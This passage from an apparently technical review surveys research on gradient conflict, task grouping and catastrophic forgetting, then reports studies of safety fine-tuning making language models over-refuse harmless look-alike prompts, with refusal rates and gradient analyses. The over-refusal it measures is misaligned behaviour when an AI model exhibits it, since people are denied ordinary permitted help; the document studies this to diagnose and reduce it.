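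Yu and colleagues also proved conditions that guarantee that one PCGrad step leaves the total loss at least as low as one step along the plain sum would. The curvature and the learning rate must be large enough, and the cosine must be no higher than −Φ, where Φ = 2‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²) is the earlier measure of how similar the two gradients' lengths are. The original example fails the cosine condition, since its cosine is −0.14 and Φ is 0.94. To meet it, A's gradient would have to be about 20 times longer or 10 times shorter than it is. With a cosine of −0.05, one gradient would have to be about 40 times longer than the other. A small negative cosine in a large model is therefore weak evidence that joint training will do harm.

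In its first tests, on a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 skills in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half. Training a separate network for each task eventually worked as well, but it needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. During the first 100 training iterations on two of the tasks, conflicting gradients, unequal gradient lengths and high curvature often occurred together, and they became less common once the network began to learn the second task. This fits the explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

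CAGrad, a later method from Liu and colleagues, searches near the average gradient g₀ for the step d that most helps the task that benefits least. It maximises the smallest of the inner products gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖, where c is between 0 and 1. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary training on the average loss. Liu and colleagues objected that PCGrad can converge to any of many trade-offs between the tasks, depending on where training starts, whereas CAGrad provably converges to a minimum of the average loss.

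*Gradient Vaccine* (2020) studied multilingual models. Gradient similarity during training correlated with how closely related two languages were and with the model's overall performance. Its method therefore pushes the updates for closely related tasks towards each other, instead of only removing conflict. Because these similarities are measured during the training run, they don't predict its outcome in advance.

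### Taking a step and reading the loss

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, wanted to know which tasks to train together. Their method, TAG (task affinity grouping), tests a step directly. It takes a trial step on task A, measures B's loss at the new weights, and then discards the step:

Z(A→B) = 1 − L_B(θ − η g_A) / L_B(θ)

This lookahead affinity is positive if the step on A lowers B's loss. For a small step, to first order, Z(A→B) ≈ η (g_A · g_B) / L_B(θ), where η is the learning rate, g_A · g_B is the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, and L_B(θ) is B's loss before the step. The measured affinity also includes the effect of curvature, because it uses B's actual loss after the step.

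Unlike a cosine, affinity depends on the gradients' lengths and can differ between the two directions. Suppose A's loss is 0.5, B's loss is 2, and a step on either task raises the other's loss by 0.1. Then Z(A→B) is −0.05 and Z(B→A) is −0.2, because the same rise is a larger share of A's loss.

Fifty and colleagues trained one network on all the tasks, averaged the affinities over the run, and used the averages to divide the tasks into groups. On nine attributes of celebrity photographs, these groups gave lower errors than groups chosen by gradient cosine. On five tasks about indoor scenes, the two methods did equally well, and TAG's groups reduced the total test loss by 10% compared with one network trained on all five tasks.

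They then used affinity to choose a single training partner for each of the nine attributes. The chosen partner was the best one for two attributes and better than the average random choice for seven, but for one attribute it was the worst. No task had an especially high or low affinity towards that attribute, so small errors could reverse the ranking.

Two further results matter for forecasts made at the start of training. Affinities from only the first quarter of the run gave groups that beat random ones by 3.67%, compared with 5.13% for affinities from the whole run, and in the earliest steps every task seemed to help every other. The best groups also depended on the training settings, which a forecast from the data alone would miss. Fifty and colleagues trained a model on each of the 511 possible combinations of the nine tasks and found that halving the batch size or doubling the learning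 rate changed which tasks belonged together. Using the groups that were best at the doubled learning rate lowered accuracy at the normal rate by 1.2% to 3.2%.

### Estimating a whole fine-tuning run

One lookahead step says little about where a long run will end. Grad-TAG, which Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024) present in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, estimates the end of the run instead. The researchers first train a base model on all the tasks, with weights θ*. They then treat the model's output h as a straight-line function of the weights:

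h(θ) ≈ h(θ*) + ∇h(θ*) · (θ − θ*)

With this approximation, training on any group of tasks becomes a logistic regression, which is much simpler and quick to solve. The solution estimates the weights of a model trained on that group, and the researchers use those weights to estimate how well the model would do on each task.

This is still a first-order method, but the regression holds only the gradients of the outputs fixed, not those of the loss. Each training example therefore has less effect as its answer becomes more likely, as in real training.

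Li, Sharma and Zhang compared the estimates with the results of trained models, on data with 100 tasks. For pairs of tasks, the estimated performance differed from the true performance by 5.7%. For a second measure, which averages a task's performance over many random groups that contain both tasks, the error was 2.7%, with about a thirtieth of the computation. On a network graph with 500 tasks, the method took 112 GPU hours to get within 5% of results that would have taken more than 8,000 hours to compute by training.

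The straight-line approximation depends on the weights staying close to the base model. Moving the weights of two language models, BERT and T5, by 1% of their total length produced a squared error of about 0.000004 in the approximation. At 10%, the error was between 0.004 and 0.005, more than a thousand times larger.

A related method, GradEx, applies the idea to fine-tuning language models. In *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it to predict the loss on a target task after fine-tuning on that task plus a chosen set of others. They first checked the straight-line formula on twelve models, from 70 million to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning from the base model moved the weights by only about 0.25% on average, or 0.19% with LoRA. At distances up to 0.25%, the formula's squared relative error stayed below 1%.

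They then compared the predicted losses with real fine-tuning results on five of the models and reported errors within 1%. These are again squared errors, so the actual errors are larger. A squared relative error of 0.0003 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7% of the loss, and the worst case, 0.0089 for GPT-2 on one dataset, to about 9%. Errors of this size could put two similar datasets in the wrong order. In practice, the estimates were still good enough for choosing data. Models trained on tasks chosen with GradEx performed within about 1% of models trained on tasks chosen by repeated real training, and choosing the tasks took less than 0.5% of the computation.

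A developer could not use either method as described to forecast from the starting checkpoint, because both begin by training on all the tasks. A developer with ten candidate datasets would have to train on all ten once, and could then estimate the effect of any combination. That first run is one reason the weights move so little afterwards, since the base model has already learned every task. A run that teaches a model something new may move the weights further. However, Li and colleagues also report a follow-up in which the first run was unnecessary for many language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which would make a forecast from the starting checkpoint possible.

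GradEx predicted fine-tuning losses well by combining gradients taken near the end point with a regression, but a simpler measure, the cosine between two tasks' average gradients, predicted them poorly. In the same work, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.1 billion weights on every pair of 38 kinds of instruction, such as "edit" and "describe". The correlation between the cosine and the results was below 0.2.

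### Well-tuned sums do as well

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) weakened the case for removing conflict between gradients. It compared PCGrad and similar methods with the plain sum of the losses, using the usual protections against overfitting for the plain sum, such as stopping early and penalising large weights. No conflict-reducing method consistently beat the plain sum on image tasks or in reinforcement learning. The plain sum also takes less compute, since it needs one backward pass per step, while most of the other methods need a separate gradient for each task.

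Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods had helped partly by limiting overfitting. Fifty and colleagues had already seen something similar. When they kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, PCGrad trained on all tasks together did worse than training on good task groups, and one rival method sometimes did worse than plain joint training. When they trained for a full 100 epochs, every method's results got worse, but PCGrad and two methods that adjust the task weights clearly beat plain joint training.

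Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They trained models to translate English into two languages, keeping the share of examples from each language fixed within a run but varying it between runs, which traced a curve of the possible trade-offs between the languages. PCGrad and competing methods only produced models at different points on the same curve. In most runs, the weights that these methods gave each task hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like a fixed weighted sum.

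For French and Romanian, with far fewer examples in Romanian, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave better test results in both languages than any conflict-reducing method. Xin and colleagues also found that results varied six to seven times as much across a coarse search over learning rates as across random seeds. A new method can therefore appear better only because the baseline was tuned less carefully. Computing separate gradients cut training speed by more than half, and using the same time to train a deeper model improved results in both languages.

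These studies tested whether removing conflict helps. Conflict might predict the outcome even if removing it doesn't help, so Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, also tested the prediction. They trained each of three target image-classification tasks alongside different random sets of other tasks, and measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient throughout training.

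More conflict between the tasks' gradients was associated with worse optimisation, in that the loss was more sensitive to small changes in the weights and gradients from different examples were less aligned. But the cosine between the tasks' gradients had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. When the target task was recognising kinds of fish, accuracy was best when it was trained alongside the tasks that conflicted with it most. Other work had found that some conflict may be necessary for joint training to beat separate training, since a task whose gradient is identical to the target's adds nothing new.

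The failure probably develops over many steps rather than in any single one. Fifty and colleagues found that lookahead affinities were almost the same whether they measured B's loss on training images or on unseen ones, with a correlation of 0.98. So a step's immediate effect on a task extends to new examples. Over thousands of steps, however, the network can reach the same training loss by different routes and end up with different accuracy. Mueller and colleagues saw such differences emerge within a few epochs.

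### An audit of conflict as a predictor

*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test so far. It studies models that both interpret and generate images. Several recent designs try to reduce conflict between these two abilities, on the assumption that less conflict will produce a better model. Testing that assumption on large models would take dozens of full training runs, so the researchers built a miniature version.

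Each "image" is a 5-by-5 grid of coloured cells. In the generation task, the model reads a description of six to eight rectangles and fills in the cells. In the understanding task, it answers a question about a grid, such as what colour a cell is. A single transformer performs both tasks with the same 3.2 million weights. Jiang and colleagues trained it 63 times, using seven ways of combining the gradients, three mixtures of data and three random seeds. They used another 30 runs to test an intervention and a larger model. They scored four checkpoints from each run, 372 in total, by average accuracy on the two tasks.

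To test whether gradient conflict predicts a run's final score, they measured conflict about a quarter of the way through each of the 63 runs and compared it with that score.

| Measured early in training | Rank correlation with final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the negative cosines | −0.198 | −0.463 to 0.079 |
| Cosine over all weights | −0.146 | −0.411 to 0.147 |
| Share of layers in conflict | 0.022 | −0.210 to 0.260 |
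| Length of the generation gradient divided by that of the understanding gradient | −0.006 | −0.264 to 0.246 |
| Training loss | −0.424 | −0.623 to −0.173 |

The abstract reports 0.145 as the strongest correlation for directional conflict, but the first row of the detailed results gives −0.198. Both intervals include zero. A cosine variant that gives more weight to the early layers reached −0.29, with an interval that just excluded zero. This sign is the opposite of what the designers of these models would expect, because better-aligned gradients went with worse scores. Early training loss, which takes no extra computation to record, was the best predictor in the table.

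The results at the end of training show how gradient conflict can be misleading. MGDA, one of the methods in the table below, follows the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. The SOAP-style method rescales each step using statistics of past gradients.

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Object cells generated correctly | Cosine | Layers in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 63.0% | 99.8% | 0.001 | 42% |
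| PCGrad-style | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 | 64% |
| CAGrad | 63.6% | 99.9% | −0.003 | 71% |
| MGDA | 38.9% | 100.0% | 0.123 | 21% |
| SOAP-style | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.002 | 39% |

MGDA had the least gradient conflict but was the worst at answering questions. The SOAP-style runs failed completely at generation, although they had about as much conflict as the plain sum.

Jiang and colleagues then reduced the conflict by removing a growing share of the overlap between the two gradients, from none to all of it, while keeping everything else the same. Full removal changed the average score by −0.002, far less than the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average conflict was only 0.005 to begin with, so there was little to remove. The procedure also removed positive overlap, and losing that help could have cancelled out any benefit from less conflict.

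Measures of the model's internal features did better. Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the features vary in, was the best of these across all checkpoints of the 63 runs. If λᵢ is the variance in direction i, the effective rank is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². Four directions with equal variance give 4, and one direction with nearly all the variance gives a value close to 1. Effective rank had a correlation of 0.702 with the score, compared with −0.187 for the best directional measure of conflict. Both correlations compare a measure with the score at the same checkpoint, so they show how well each measure tracks a model's current performance, but not whether an early effective rank predicts the final score.

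The audit is also limited by its tiny, artificial model and world, although a version with 6.7 million weights gave similar results. Of the 63 configurations, 47 mastered generation. Nearly all the variation in their scores came from understanding, where the plain sum, PCGrad and CAGrad were on average within about one percentage point of each other. With 63 runs, the audit could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more, so it could have missed a weaker link between conflict and the outcome.

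The audit also trained on both tasks throughout, so it provides limited evidence about narrow fine-tuning. In the two-weight example, joint training lowers B's loss by 0.9 despite the conflict, because every step includes B's own gradient. Training only on A raises B's loss by 0.1, and no gradient from B corrects the damage in later steps. Conflict could therefore be a poor predictor in joint training but a useful one when a model learns a new task after an old one.

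## Forgetting earlier skills when learning a new one

*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (McCloskey and Cohen, 1989) is the classic demonstration of forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the sums that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, and then trained it only on sums that involve a two, such as 4 + 2. The network learned the second set but soon could no longer do the first. Researchers now usually call this catastrophic forgetting.

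The network gets worse at the old sums because it uses the same weights for both sets. Learning that 4 + 2 is 6 changes weights that also help to compute 4 + 1, and unlike in joint training, nothing in the data corrects the damage. Narrow fine-tuning is like the second stage of the experiment, because a model that trains only on refusals gets no further practice at arithmetic.

### Checking each step against stored examples

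If forgetting comes from steps that raise the loss on old tasks, it should help to check each step before taking it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, did this by storing a few examples from every earlier task. Their method, GEM, computes the gradient g on the new data and the gradient g_k on the stored examples from each earlier task k. It then requires that

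g · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

To first order, a step that passes this test raises none of the old losses. If g fails, GEM replaces it with the closest vector g̃ that passes, found by minimising ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every k.

With one earlier task, GEM uses the same projection as PCGrad but corrects only the new task's gradient. In the two-weight example, the projection turns (2, 1) into (2.1, 0.7). The inner product with the new task's gradient falls only from 5 to 4.9, so the corrected step keeps 98% of the progress on the new task.

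Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on a sequence of 20 tasks. Each task had 1,000 training examples and required the network to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle. The table shows the average accuracy over all 20 tasks after the last task, and the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks since the network finished learning each one.

| Training | Accuracy, 1 pass | Change on earlier tasks | Accuracy, 5 passes | Change on earlier tasks |
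|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one task after another | 53% | −8 points | 43% | −40 points |
| GEM, one task after another | 86% | +5 points | 89% | −2 points |
| Ordinary, all tasks shuffled together | 83% | n/a | 89% | n/a |

GEM did about as well as a network trained on all the tasks together. A network trained the ordinary way forgot far more after five passes over each task than after one pass over the same tasks.

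This is strong evidence that the sign of the overlap matters, but because GEM measures the overlap again at every step, the result doesn't show that the overlap at the start could have predicted the damage. The repeated measurement also slows training, which took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for the ordinary network. A faster version, A-GEM, checks only the average loss over all the stored examples. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) points out that this protects individual tasks less well, because one old task can get worse while the others improve.

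### Overlap between outputs

When a network has learned an old task perfectly, the gradient of that task's loss, g_k, is zero, so every new step passes GEM's test, however harmful. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, noticed this problem in a variant of GEM, which gives the least protection to the tasks the network knows best. A first-order forecast has the same weakness, because it predicts no change at the minimum of the old task's loss, whatever the new data are.

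Doan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss. These can be large even when the outputs are exactly right. They define forgetting as the total squared change in the network's predictions on the old task, and they assume that the tangent kernel, which measures how a change on one input carries over to another, stays constant during training. For one new task, they show that

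forgetting = Σ (f_after(x) − f_before(x))² ≤ σ² cos²θ ‖Mr‖²

The three factors on the right have simple meanings. σ is the largest singular value of the old task's output gradients, and measures how strongly the old outputs respond to changes in the weights. r lists the errors that the network makes on the new task before training, and ‖Mr‖ is the distance that the weights move to correct them. θ is the smallest angle between the weight changes that affect the old outputs and those that the new task can produce. Its cosine is the largest singular value of the overlap matrix,

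O = V_oldᵀ V_new

where the columns of each V are the main directions of that task's output gradients.

The bound guarantees little forgetting if the tasks use separate directions or if the new task requires little learning. Forgetting may or may not occur when the bound is high. Because the formula squares the change in each prediction, it also counts changes that improve the old answers. High overlap in this sense therefore differs from gradient conflict, which has a sign and refers only to harm.

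In a test with 15 tasks of rotated digits, accuracy fell less when overlap was lower, as the theory predicts. However, the theory's main assumption, that the kernel stays constant, did not hold on the handwritten-digit datasets.

Doan and colleagues also compared A-GEM with orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which stores the gradients of the model's outputs on earlier tasks and removes those directions from each new update. The figures below are their measure of forgetting, in percentage points of accuracy.

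| Tasks | Ordinary training | A-GEM | OGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 29.6 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| Groups of photographs (Split CIFAR) | 22.7 | 31.4 | 8.3 |

A-GEM led to more forgetting than ordinary training on the photographs, but less than OGD on the digits. The digits result may be because, as Doan and colleagues point out, A-GEM recomputes its gradients at the current weights, while OGD's stored gradients go out of date as the kernel changes. On the photographs, the kernel settled after the first task, so OGD's stored gradients stayed accurate. A forecast from the starting checkpoint also uses stored gradients, so it should work best when the kernel barely changes.

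### Why the most similar task is not the most harmful

As a new task becomes more like the old one, two factors in the bound change in opposite directions. The gradient overlap between the tasks rises, but the network makes fewer errors on the new task and has less to learn.

In a two-weight example, the model predicts the inner product of its weights and the input. The weights and the old input are both (1, 0), so the model correctly predicts 1 on the old input. The new input has length 1 and a cosine of c with the old one, and its correct answer is also 1. The model predicts c, so its error is 1 − c. Training on the new input until that error is zero changes the old prediction by c(1 − c).

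| Cosine between inputs | Error on new task before training | Change in old prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting is greatest when the old and new tasks are halfway between unrelated and identical. The gradient of the old task's loss is zero in every row, so a first-order forecast would be no forgetting.

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found the same pattern in image networks, after two experiments that seemed to contradict each other. In the first, a network learned to tell apart two objects, such as ships and trucks, or two animals, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less when both pairs were of the same kind. In the second, the network first learned four categories, two animals and two objects, and then a new pair. This time it forgot more of the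 categories that were similar to the new pair. After learning two new objects, it forgot the old objects more than the old animals.

This happens because similarity depends on what the network has already learned. A network trained only on ships and trucks hasn't learned to represent animals differently from objects, so it represents every new task as fairly similar to the first, and the less similar tasks cause more forgetting. A network that starts with all four categories has to learn to separate animals from objects. Learning new objects then causes little forgetting of the animals, because the network represents the two so differently.

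Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by adding a third category, "other", to the first stage of a two-category experiment. This category contained images from categories that neither task used, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. When they blended the old images with new ones in varying proportions, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.

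The subject of a dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict what training on it will damage. A developer can't tell whether questions about explosives are close to questions about fireworks just by reading them, because that depends on the model's internal representations. This is a reason to measure overlap in the starting checkpoint.

Ramasesh and colleagues also found where in the network the forgetting happened. After the second stage, they reset some layers to the values they had after the first. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of layers nearest the input restored far less. This gives some support for measuring overlap only in a model's last blocks, although the experiments used image networks, not language models.

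Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found that similarity between tasks had no statistically significant effect of its own on forgetting. In each of 100 trials, a simple program learned to reach a goal in as few steps as possible and then learned a second task of the same kind. But the program kept a separate table entry for each action in each position, so it lacked the shared weights that cause interference in a neural network.

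### A simple case where overlap works

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* studies forgetting in simulated electrical circuits, where training adjusts how well each connection conducts. The first task is to output 1 volt for one input pattern and 0 for another. If the second task reverses these outputs, its gradient points in the opposite direction. In one typical run, learning the reversed task raised the loss on the first from 0.08 to 0.49. Further training on the first task recovered most of the original performance.

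The paper also reports experiments in which the second task had random target voltages. Gradient overlap at the start of the second stage had a correlation of −0.69 with forgetting, so more conflict tended to mean more forgetting. But the target for the first input pattern minus the target for the second had a stronger correlation, −0.94. This simpler measure directly shows whether the new task reverses the old one, and it requires no gradients. Most language-model datasets have no equally obvious summary, but the result is another reason to compare gradient forecasts with simple baselines.

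In circuits with 40 nodes, average forgetting rose from 0.21 with 300 training steps per task to 0.78 with 3,000, while the final loss on the second task fell from 0.195 to 0.013. A model can thus appear to forget little because it has barely learned the new task, so a fair comparison needs equal performance on it. A cosine measured before training also doesn't reflect how many steps will follow, so it can't determine how much the model will forget.

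### Which questions a language model forgets

*Learning the Mechanism of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests gradient overlap on individual questions. The researchers gave five Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They trained each model on the questions it got wrong, then checked which of the others it no longer answered correctly.

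They measured the inner product between the gradient of each correctly answered question and the gradient of the training questions. They ranked the questions with a negative inner product by its magnitude, then compared the most conflicting third with the least conflicting third. The table shows four of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Forgotten, strongest conflict | Forgotten, weakest conflict |
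|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 137 (48.9%) | 4 (1.4%) |
| Qwen 7B, ARC-C (school science) | 17 (5.1%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| Llama 1B, ARC-C | 91 (100%) | 6 (6.6%) |
| Llama 3B, MedQA (medicine) | 32 (12.6%) | 28 (11.1%) |

The strongly conflicting third lost more answers in all 20 combinations, usually by a wide margin. The size of the overlap was informative, but its sign alone was almost useless. Judging by the percentages for Qwen 1.5B on MMLU, about 840 of the roughly 880 questions the model had answered correctly had negative overlap, yet it forgot only 188 of them.

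Part of that information may have come from the model's original confidence in its answers rather than from conflict between the tasks. A question that the model only just answers correctly has a longer gradient than one it answers with near certainty, so its inner product will tend to be larger. A small change to the model is also more likely to make that answer wrong. Ranking the questions by original confidence would check this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

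The paper also doesn't state at which checkpoint the researchers took the gradients, so the result may be a forecast of forgetting or only an explanation of it afterward. The result is good evidence that conflict and forgetting occur together, but not that a developer could have predicted which skills would be lost.

The choice of optimiser also makes forecasting harder. The table shows results from training Qwen 1.5B on the same MMLU questions with three optimisers.

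| Optimiser | New answers learned | Old answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 168 | 188 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 341 | 450 |
| Adam | 647 | 203 |

With momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients, the model forgot more than twice as many answers as with Adam and learned about half as many. The raw gradients at the starting checkpoint are identical for all three optimizers, so an overlap computed from them alone can't predict these differences. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA made little difference. With plain gradient descent, the model learned the same number of new answers and forgot 176 old ones instead of 188.

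The researchers also tested the explanation by freezing the weights whose slopes conflicted and training only the others. They used half of the correctly answered questions to decide which weights to freeze. On the other half, Qwen 1.5B forgot 46 MMLU answers, compared with 110 after ordinary fine-tuning, and learned about as many new ones. When they instead mixed the first half into the training data, the model forgot 61. With prompts worded differently from those in training, freezing still reduced forgotten answers from 263 to 98.

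This supports the claim that conflict causes some of the forgetting. It also suggests that a sample of questions can represent other questions from the same benchmark, which a probe set needs to do. But a probe set for a broad behaviour, such as honesty, has to generalise much further.

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tune an instruction-tuned model for a fixed number of steps to correct its error on a single example. A separate classifier predicts whether this update will make the model forget a given example that it learned earlier. The classifier takes only the new example and the old one as input, so it can make the prediction before the update. A developer could measure forgetting directly by running the updated model on all the old examples, but doing this after every correction would take a lot of computation.

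The classifier learns from the results of previous updates, so it needs more than the starting checkpoint and the data to make a forecast. Someone first has to correct a number of errors and record what the model forgot after each correction. This may be reasonable for a developer who makes many small corrections to one model, but the method is less useful for a single large run of safety training.

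### How far the model's answers have moved

Gradient overlap requires examples of the old skill. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a way to predict forgetting using only prompts from the new task. They measure how far fine-tuning has changed the model's answers to those prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average over prompts x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

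Here π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability for answer y, and π(y | x) is the fine-tuned model's. KL is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and large when the fine-tuned model makes the original model's usual answers unlikely.

Suppose two answers to a question are equally correct, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. KL is 0.02 if fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.51 if it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The model is correct every time in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't reflect the difference.

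Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small experiment in which several answers could be equally correct. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothes and to label digits as odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. They then fine-tuned it only on the digits, in hundreds of runs with different methods and learning rates, and measured forgetting on the clothing task. For each possible predictor of forgetting, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

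| Change measured after fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, as defined above | 0.96 |
| KL with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The change in the answers tracked forgetting much more closely than the change in the weights, even when the researchers gave more importance to the weights that most affected the output. They didn't include gradient overlap in this comparison. They fitted each curve to completed runs, so an R² of 0.96 measures how closely the points follow a curve and doesn't show how accurately it would predict new runs.

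In the language-model experiments, the researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. R² was lower, at 0.71, which they attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and a smaller KL than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model was already likely to give, whereas supervised data may push it towards very different answers even when its own were just as good.

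Shenfeld and colleagues ran another test on the digits to separate the effect of KL from that of the training method. They calculated which fully correct labels would change the model's probabilities least, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The model then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that developers who write refusals by hand might do less damage if they keep the wording closer to the model's own, although the study didn't test safety data.

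The digit experiment also connects KL to gradients. At every training step, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the cosine between the change in the weights and the gradient of the loss on the clothes, which they call the forgetting direction. A positive cosine means the step makes the network worse at recognising clothes. Steps that produced a larger KL on the digits tended to point more in that direction. They call the correlation strong, but they give no coefficient and report it only for this small network. They also say they don't know why a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge.

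KL can be measured only after the model has changed, so it can't be used to forecast forgetting from the starting checkpoint. It can still serve as a warning during training, and it's easy to monitor because the developer already has the prompts. But it can't be used to tell which skill is at risk, because the calculation uses no examples of old skills. A high KL after 100 steps of refusal training would be a reason to run more tests, but the developer would still have to decide whether to test arithmetic, honesty or answers to harmless questions.

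## When safety training causes over-refusal and other side effects

Over-refusal is a good test for gradient forecasts because the skill at risk is so close to the behaviour safety training targets. A model should refuse to explain how to kill someone but should answer "How do I kill someone in COD Mobile?", which is about a video game. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used this question to show an automatic judge what over-refusal looks like. They also measured gradients and used them to predict how a training step changes a model's preference for refusing.

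For their main results, they took 225 questions from XSTest and 1,269 from the hard subset of OR-Bench, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether a model wrongly refused each one. The compliance rate is the share of questions that the model does not refuse. The table shows this rate before and after LoRA fine-tuning on 500 other examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 100 harmless requests that look harmful, also with helpful answers.

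| Model | XSTest, before | XSTest, after | OR-Bench-Hard, before | OR-Bench-Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 69.8% | 80.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.0% | 89.8% | 26.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.1% | 89.8% | 20.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.0% | 96.9% | 84.4% | 86.0% |

Compliance mostly rose, as expected, since a fifth of the training data was examples of how to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. But the same run improved Gemma's results on XSTest and worsened them on OR-Bench-Hard, so a probe set built from one benchmark could mispredict results on the other.

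An average refusal rate can also hide which questions a model refuses. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time when given harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to trick a model into misbehaving). It refused about 9% of the prompts on all four attempts, compared with the 0.1% expected if every prompt had the same chance of a refusal. A small probe set could easily miss these prompts.

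A model can also comply with a request without being helpful. Three people rated 200 answers from the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and counted 21.5% as refusals, but only 66.5% as both helpful and correct.

### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

One explanation for over-refusal is that the model represents harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes in similar ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared the model's internal activations and found that look-alikes were closer to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts were. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the similarity to wording. Even without its openly harmful words, a harmful training prompt can still contain words that act as a cue for refusal. The harmless questions that models refused had activations closer to those of these cues than the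 questions they answered did.

Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in each layer of Llama 2 7B to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless prompts that resemble them. Its AUC peaked at 0.858 in layer 13 and fell to 0.678 by layer 29. The model therefore has information about which prompts are harmful, but that information is harder to extract near the output.

Similar activations make overlapping gradients more likely but do not guarantee them, because the gradient also depends on the answer. The 2025 study inferred shared gradient directions from activations, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the gradients.

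They computed a gradient for each of 200 harmful prompts paired with a refusal, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that these gradients share. If σⱼ is the strength of direction j, the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies in the strongest k directions is

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where r is the number of directions with non-zero strength. If 200 gradients of equal length all pointed in unrelated directions, the strongest ten directions would hold about 5% of the total. For harmful prompts with refusals, they held 78%.

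Some of this concentration arises because most refusals use similar words. To measure how much, Chen and colleagues paired ordinary prompts with the same refusals. They also repeated the calculation after subtracting each group's average gradient, which removes the part shared by all examples in the group.

| Prompts and answers | Share in ten directions | Share after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
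| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Ordinary prompts, refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Ordinary prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Replacing only the answers to ordinary prompts with refusals nearly doubled the concentration, but subtracting the average removed most of that increase. The harmful group remained much more concentrated. Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts and refusals interact to produce the pattern, but the harmful prompts may instead resemble one another more than the ordinary ones do. The comparison did not include a group that paired harmful prompts with helpful answers, which would have tested this.

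### Predicting the change in the refusal margin

For a harmless look-alike x, let y_ref be a refusal and y_help a helpful answer. The refusal margin is

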